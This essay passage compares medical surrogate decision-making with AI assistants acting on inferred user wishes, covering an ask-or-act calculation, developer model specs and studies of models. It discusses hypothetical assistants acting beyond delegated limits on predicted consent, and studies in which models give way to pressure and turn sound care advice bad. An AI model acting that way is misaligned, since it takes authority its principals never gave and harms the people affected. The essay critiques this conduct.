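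*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests setting the default by learning people's interests from their behaviour, stated preferences or measured well-being, and combining this with the "reasonable person" standards that the law already sets for some roles. The designer's task is narrower than a surrogate's because only the interests at stake in that role matter, so a designer of tax software does not need to consider whether its users should have children.

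### Most users can be asked

The comparison is weakest in the last row of the table. In medicine, substituted judgment applies only when the patient cannot decide. A doctor who operated on a conscious adult without asking, because an accurate model predicted that she would consent, would be acting unlawfully. Under English law, decision-makers must also consider whether and when the patient is likely to regain capacity, so that they can postpone decisions that can wait. Unlike the surveyor's son, who had nobody to ask, the translator's assistant can ask the translator once the plane lands.

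Asking burdens the user, though, and an assistant that asked about everything would be useless. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant has guessed correctly, *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and *k* the loss from asking. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. If the user's answer removes the risk, the assistant should ask whenever *k* is less than (1 − *p*) × *L*.

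The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). Suppose answering a question takes this user one minute. If the assistant moves a file she needs into an archive folder, she loses five minutes finding it. If it permanently deletes the file, she loses 20 hours redoing the work. The table uses the average surrogate's accuracy of 68% and a much higher accuracy of 95%.

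| Action | Accuracy | Expected loss from acting without asking | Should it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the file | 68% | 1.6 minutes | Yes |
| Archive the file | 95% | 15 seconds | No |
| Delete the file | 68% | 6.4 hours | Yes |
| Delete the file | 95% | 1 hour | Yes |

The assistant would need to be right more than 99.9% of the time before it deleted a file without asking. It can avoid needing that accuracy by archiving the file instead, much as doctors and families sometimes agree to try a treatment and stop if it fails.

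The calculation assumes that the assistant knows its own accuracy. An assistant that believes it is right 95% of the time, but is right only 68% of the time, will ask too seldom. The burden of asking also varies. An unconscious patient cannot be asked, so her surrogate has to act on a guess. For an ordinary user, the burden grows with the number of questions. Someone interrupted forty times a day may start approving requests without reading them, and then the questions take time but remove very little risk.

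Doctors ask patients even when they expect them to choose badly, and they accept the answer because the decision belongs to the patient. An assistant that counted only mistakes would not always ask. If its guess is right with probability *p*, the user's answer is right with probability *q*, and a mistake causes a loss *L*, then asking is worth (*q* − *p*) × *L*, so the assistant should never ask a user whose answers are less reliable than its guesses. This calculation is reasonable within tasks the user has delegated, but it is a poor way to determine which tasks she has delegated.

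### One model, many users

A surrogate's mistake affects one patient, while a model can repeat the same mistake for everyone who uses it. If a million users face the same choice and the model is right for 95% of them, it fails 50,000 people. A million human assistants with the same accuracy would fail just as many, but their errors would be scattered, while the model's tend to fall on the same kind of person each time, the one whose wishes don't fit the usual pattern.

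*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order telling staff not to attempt resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on these records may reproduce or widen the gap, without distinguishing patients who want resuscitation from patients who never discussed it. But a developer can measure a model's repeated mistake and correct it for everyone, whereas nobody keeps a record of family members' mistaken guesses. The scale at which a model can repeat a mistake is therefore a strong reason to test it on different groups before it acts for them, but a weak reason to prefer human guesses.

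An assistant can also change the wishes it is trying to infer, whereas a son deciding for his unconscious mother may misread her past but cannot change it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that AI suggestions influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep the final say. The translator might approve a hundred of her assistant's draft replies because each is good enough. If the assistant then treats those approvals as evidence of how she likes to deal with clients, it is partly inferring her preferences from its own choices.

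### Is a predicted yes consent?

Buchanan and Brock argue that an advance directive is an act, not only evidence of what the person wants. This suggests that an assistant should not treat its prediction that someone would agree as permission. A man who correctly predicts that his neighbour would lend him her car still has to ask for it. The translator's assistant may be sure, and right, that she would accept the weekend job, but that does not give it the authority to accept for her.

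The objection to this lesson is that people rely on presumed permission all the time, and delegation would be pointless if they couldn't. When the translator gave the assistant access to her email, she agreed in advance to a range of actions that she would not review. Within that range, the assistant does what she asked by predicting her wishes. The lesson therefore applies to the limits of the range, which she has to set herself. The assistant cannot extend them by predicting that she would have agreed to more.

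A patient who clearly appoints an AI as her proxy may still never have considered a decision it makes for her. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) imagines an application, CareDecider, that a patient appoints by signing a legal form. In the example, a car accident has left a woman in a coma with almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She once told CareDecider that she was strongly religious, and 97% of strongly religious users in its database wanted life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances. From this and other information, CareDecider reports with 94% confidence that she would want tube feeding. McElfresh and colleagues list among the risks that she may never have thought about this decision.

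They contrast it with PrefList, an application that may run on an identical model but uses it only to choose questions. A 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission opens an account. Because the cancer may return, PrefList asks whether his preferences would change if he had a year to live, and then if he had a month. His doctors see his answers but no prediction. Bias is still possible and is harder to notice. For example, a model trained mainly on older white men might ask other people unhelpful questions. Still, PrefList seems the better pattern for an assistant whose user is available, because the assistant can use its guess about what she wants to find the one question worth interrupting her to ask.

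### Should the evidence rise with the stakes?

The desktop cleanup calculation supports a second lesson from medicine, that a surrogate or assistant needs better evidence when more is at stake. Some American courts apply the same reasoning when they require clear and convincing evidence before life support is stopped.

The lesson is wrong if it assumes that doing nothing is safe. Justice Brennan made this objection in *Cruzan*, and it applies even more often to an assistant. Suppose the translator has scheduled a €4,000 payment for tonight, and the assistant suspects that the account belongs to a fraudster but cannot reach her. Holding a genuine payment would cost her a €40 late fee. By the formula used for *Cruzan*, the assistant should hold the payment if the probability of fraud is above 40 / (40 + 4,000), or about 1%. Although a lot is at stake, the assistant needs very little evidence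 to hold the payment, because doing nothing and letting a fraudulent payment through would be a much worse mistake than delaying a genuine one.

The evidence an assistant needs before acting on someone's inferred wishes should rise with the harm of acting wrongly relative to the harm of wrongly holding back, so someone has to estimate both. In *Martin*, the Michigan court counted mainly one of these harms and therefore required proof that hardly any patient could have left.

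### Does accuracy give authority?

In medicine, relatives become surrogates without having to show that they can predict the patient's wishes. The surveyor's son gets his authority from a statute, so a doctor who could predict her wishes better would not replace him. On this view, accurately predicting a person's wishes never entitles an AI assistant to decide for them.

People seem to want a human involved when an AI represents their wishes about end-of-life care. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), participants worked with an AI agent for advance care planning and imagined it as their legal proxy. Some wanted it to represent or even argue for their preferences, but they still wanted a clinician or relative involved. One participant, who had agreed with the agent in three of five scenarios, said that for now they could trust only the doctor. Another thought the agent would be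 better than no decision, and sometimes better than relatives who want you to live no matter what. A relative who makes the decision has to explain it to the rest of the family, and perhaps to a judge. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that delegating can shift accountability, and that people may be especially reluctant to delegate morally consequential decisions.

But accuracy also matters to authority. The President's Commission favoured relatives partly because they usually know most about the patient. If their authority rests partly on that knowledge, a system that knows the user better also has some claim to authority, and a relative who regularly misjudges the patient loses some. The most accurate view seems to be that authority comes from another source, such as appointment by the user, but is conditional on reliability.

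The more decisions a person hands over to an AI assistant, the more reliable it must be. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves what is required for *universal delegation*, which means being willing to let an AI system make any decision. If the system's values differ from the principal's, the two must still be nearly perfectly aligned. If their values match, the principal must totally trust the system's beliefs. The proof assumes that the principal and the system are rational and that the system's reasoning is transparent, so the conditions are probably harder to meet for real systems. The result does not rule out narrower delegation. A translator who hands over only her calendar can accept a much less reliable assistant.

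### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, asks for help that reflects care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". In medical terms, intentions correspond to substituted judgment and interests to best interests, and the phrase does not rank them. Anthropic also asks Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, which resembles the law's presumption that adults have capacity. This limits how far a concern for interests can go, but a model still has to decide what to do when a capable adult asks for something that will hurt her.

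Anthropic also generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate the situation that arises. Critics of advance directives make the same complaint about them. Anthropic accepts that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. Claude also differs from a medical surrogate in having several principals: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Anthropic's models, and the users. A surrogate with divided loyalties would raise questions about a conflict of interest.

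OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. Its October 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant to follow a chain of command, consider which actions depend on a guess about what the user wants, and check with the user where appropriate. This resembles the calculation above, without the numbers. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it described a balance between working to understand the user's goals and not steering the user with an agenda.

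OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company does not want its models to try to benefit humanity on their own initiative. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging moral questions for a very large number of people. This argument also has some force against defaults based on a judgment of what is good for an individual user. A family that disagrees with a doctor about a patient's best interests can go to court, but a user who would disagree with a default often cannot tell that it exists.

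### How well do models follow individual wishes?

These documents describe intentions, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may not always live up to them. Three experiments bear on how models behave.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested whether language models could predict a person's choices from examples of that person's other choices. It used choices that 132 people had made between two patients who needed the same kidney. The examples barely helped. With them, eight models reached accuracies between 51% and 64%, where random guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% without the examples to 57% with them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

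The same researchers found that models seldom express indecision, which matters more for an assistant that is supposed to ask. When people could choose to flip a coin between the two patients, they often did, but most models almost never did. The models still rarely took the option when the researchers reworded it in several ways, including "I need more information". Training on people's choices made some models express indecision more often, but more than 60% of their undecided answers came where the human had made a choice. They also chose a patient in more than three quarters of the cases where the human was undecided.

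In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, the physician Basu (2026) tested how four models respond when a patient states her values outright. Each model was given a cancer case and a cardiology case, either with one of twelve statements about the patient's values, such as caring more about quality of life than its length, or with no statement. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was from 1 to 5. All four acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, out of a possible 4. Depending on the model, the ratings moved in the expected direction between 62.5% and 100% of the time. When one model had to list the patient's values before answering, its ratings moved slightly less.

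A small change in a model's rating is not always a fault, because some treatments are right for nearly any patient, and Basu did not establish how large the correct change would be. The numbers are also preliminary, because the study used two cases, ran each once and had the models rate themselves. The ratings for patients who stated no preference may matter more. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Each model had a default for how much treatment to favor, and the default applied to a patient would depend on which company's software her hospital had bought.

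In the most recent test, from October 2026, the person giving instructions is not the one who bears the consequences. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, wrote 450 cases about caring for older adults, children and animals. In some conversations, the simulated user kept asking for an option that clinical guidance treats as worse. When it did, the share of cases in which initially sound advice turned bad rose by 10 to 51 percentage points across six models.

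The researchers then took 112 cases of older patients who could plausibly have sought advice themselves. In one version the patient asked for the worse option, and in the other an adult child did. Over five turns, the request increased bad advice by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and 33.4 points when it came from the child. That difference could easily be chance, so the models gave way to patients and caregivers about equally.

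A patient may refuse good treatment for her own reasons, but a daughter acting as her surrogate may refuse it only on the basis of what her mother would want or what is good for her. The two requests can justify the same medical advice, as Mishra and colleagues point out, but they call for different next steps. With the daughter, the obvious step is to ask what her mother wants. When a caregiver pressed for the worse option, the models asked what the patient wanted or suggested finding out in only 12.6% of the replies where their advice first went wrong, and in 17.5% of final replies where it had stayed sound.

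The conversations were simulated and an AI model graded them, which probably exaggerates the effect. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample found that pressing for the worse option increased bad advice by 17 to 20 points, while the automatic grader found an increase of 47 points on the same cases. For cases involving children, an instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. The instruction cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad advice from 40% to 32% when the simulated parent pressed for the worse option and gave a reason, such as fear or practical difficulty.

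### When the user cannot follow the options

The main objection to applying medical doctrine to AI is that users can speak for themselves, but this may become less true as systems grow more capable. An AI system might negotiate a 3,000-page contract with another AI system and offer its user four versions, whose consequences depend on interactions that no human lawyer could trace. She could say "the second one", but she might not understand or weigh the choice any better than a delirious patient would. Applying the legal test of capacity to her would extend it well beyond anything courts have used it for.

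If so, her actual answer loses much of its value, and the system has to ask what she would choose if she understood. One version of this idea in AI research is the *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2016. A person and a machine both work towards the person's goals, but only the person knows what they are, so the machine has to learn them from what she does. *From Delegates to Trustees* puts this approach on the trustee's side because the machine acts on an estimate of the person's true welfare, whereas a delegate would imitate her past choices. A system that imitated the bus driver would copy her mistaken refusal of a ventilator, but one that had worked out why she refused might correct it.

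Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) goes further. *From Delegates to Trustees* summarises extrapolated volition as the idea that AI would follow the values people would have if they knew more, reasoned better and could think for longer. Yudkowsky applied this to humanity as a whole, and the AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

Both ideas share the difficulties of idealizing a patient. The bus driver's husband had to decide how much to change about her in his imagination before asking what she would want, and each change left him with less evidence and more room for his own opinions. A machine extrapolating a user's values faces the same choice, and the user cannot check the result because, by assumption, she does not understand the matter well enough. An assistance game avoids part of this problem while the machine is uncertain about what she wants,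 because the ask-or-act calculation then gives it a reason to ask her. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

The argument also sets too high a standard for capacity. Few patients could evaluate a surgical technique, and the law does not expect them to. The surgeon explains the likely results, risks and alternatives in terms the patient can weigh. If capacity required an expert's knowledge, nobody who needed an expert would have it. Similarly, the user with the contract may be able to choose well between "more money now" and "less risk of losing the house" if the summary is honest.

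People also delegate to experts without giving up authority over them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses administrative law as a model. Legislatures hand decisions to agencies that know more than they do and that may drift from their original goals. The law sets out when and what a legislature may delegate, and which procedures control the agency. Nobody treats the legislature as incapacitated. But the model depends on agencies giving reasons that outsiders can assess, and Caputo warns that people may not be able to understand an AI system's decisions or tell whether they serve the user's interests.

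In the hardest cases, no honest summary would be good enough, and comparing the user to a patient becomes fair. In medicine, though, the expert would still not decide alone. A doctor proposes treatment, a surrogate speaks for the patient, and a court or ethics committee can overrule them. An AI system that judged its user unable to understand, worked out what she would have wanted and then carried it out would be doing all three jobs, on behalf of a company that may profit from the result. A user who cannot compare four contracts can probably still choose someone independent to check them, and forbid the system to sign anything until that person has done so, just as a patient who cannot choose a treatment may still be able to name a surrogate.
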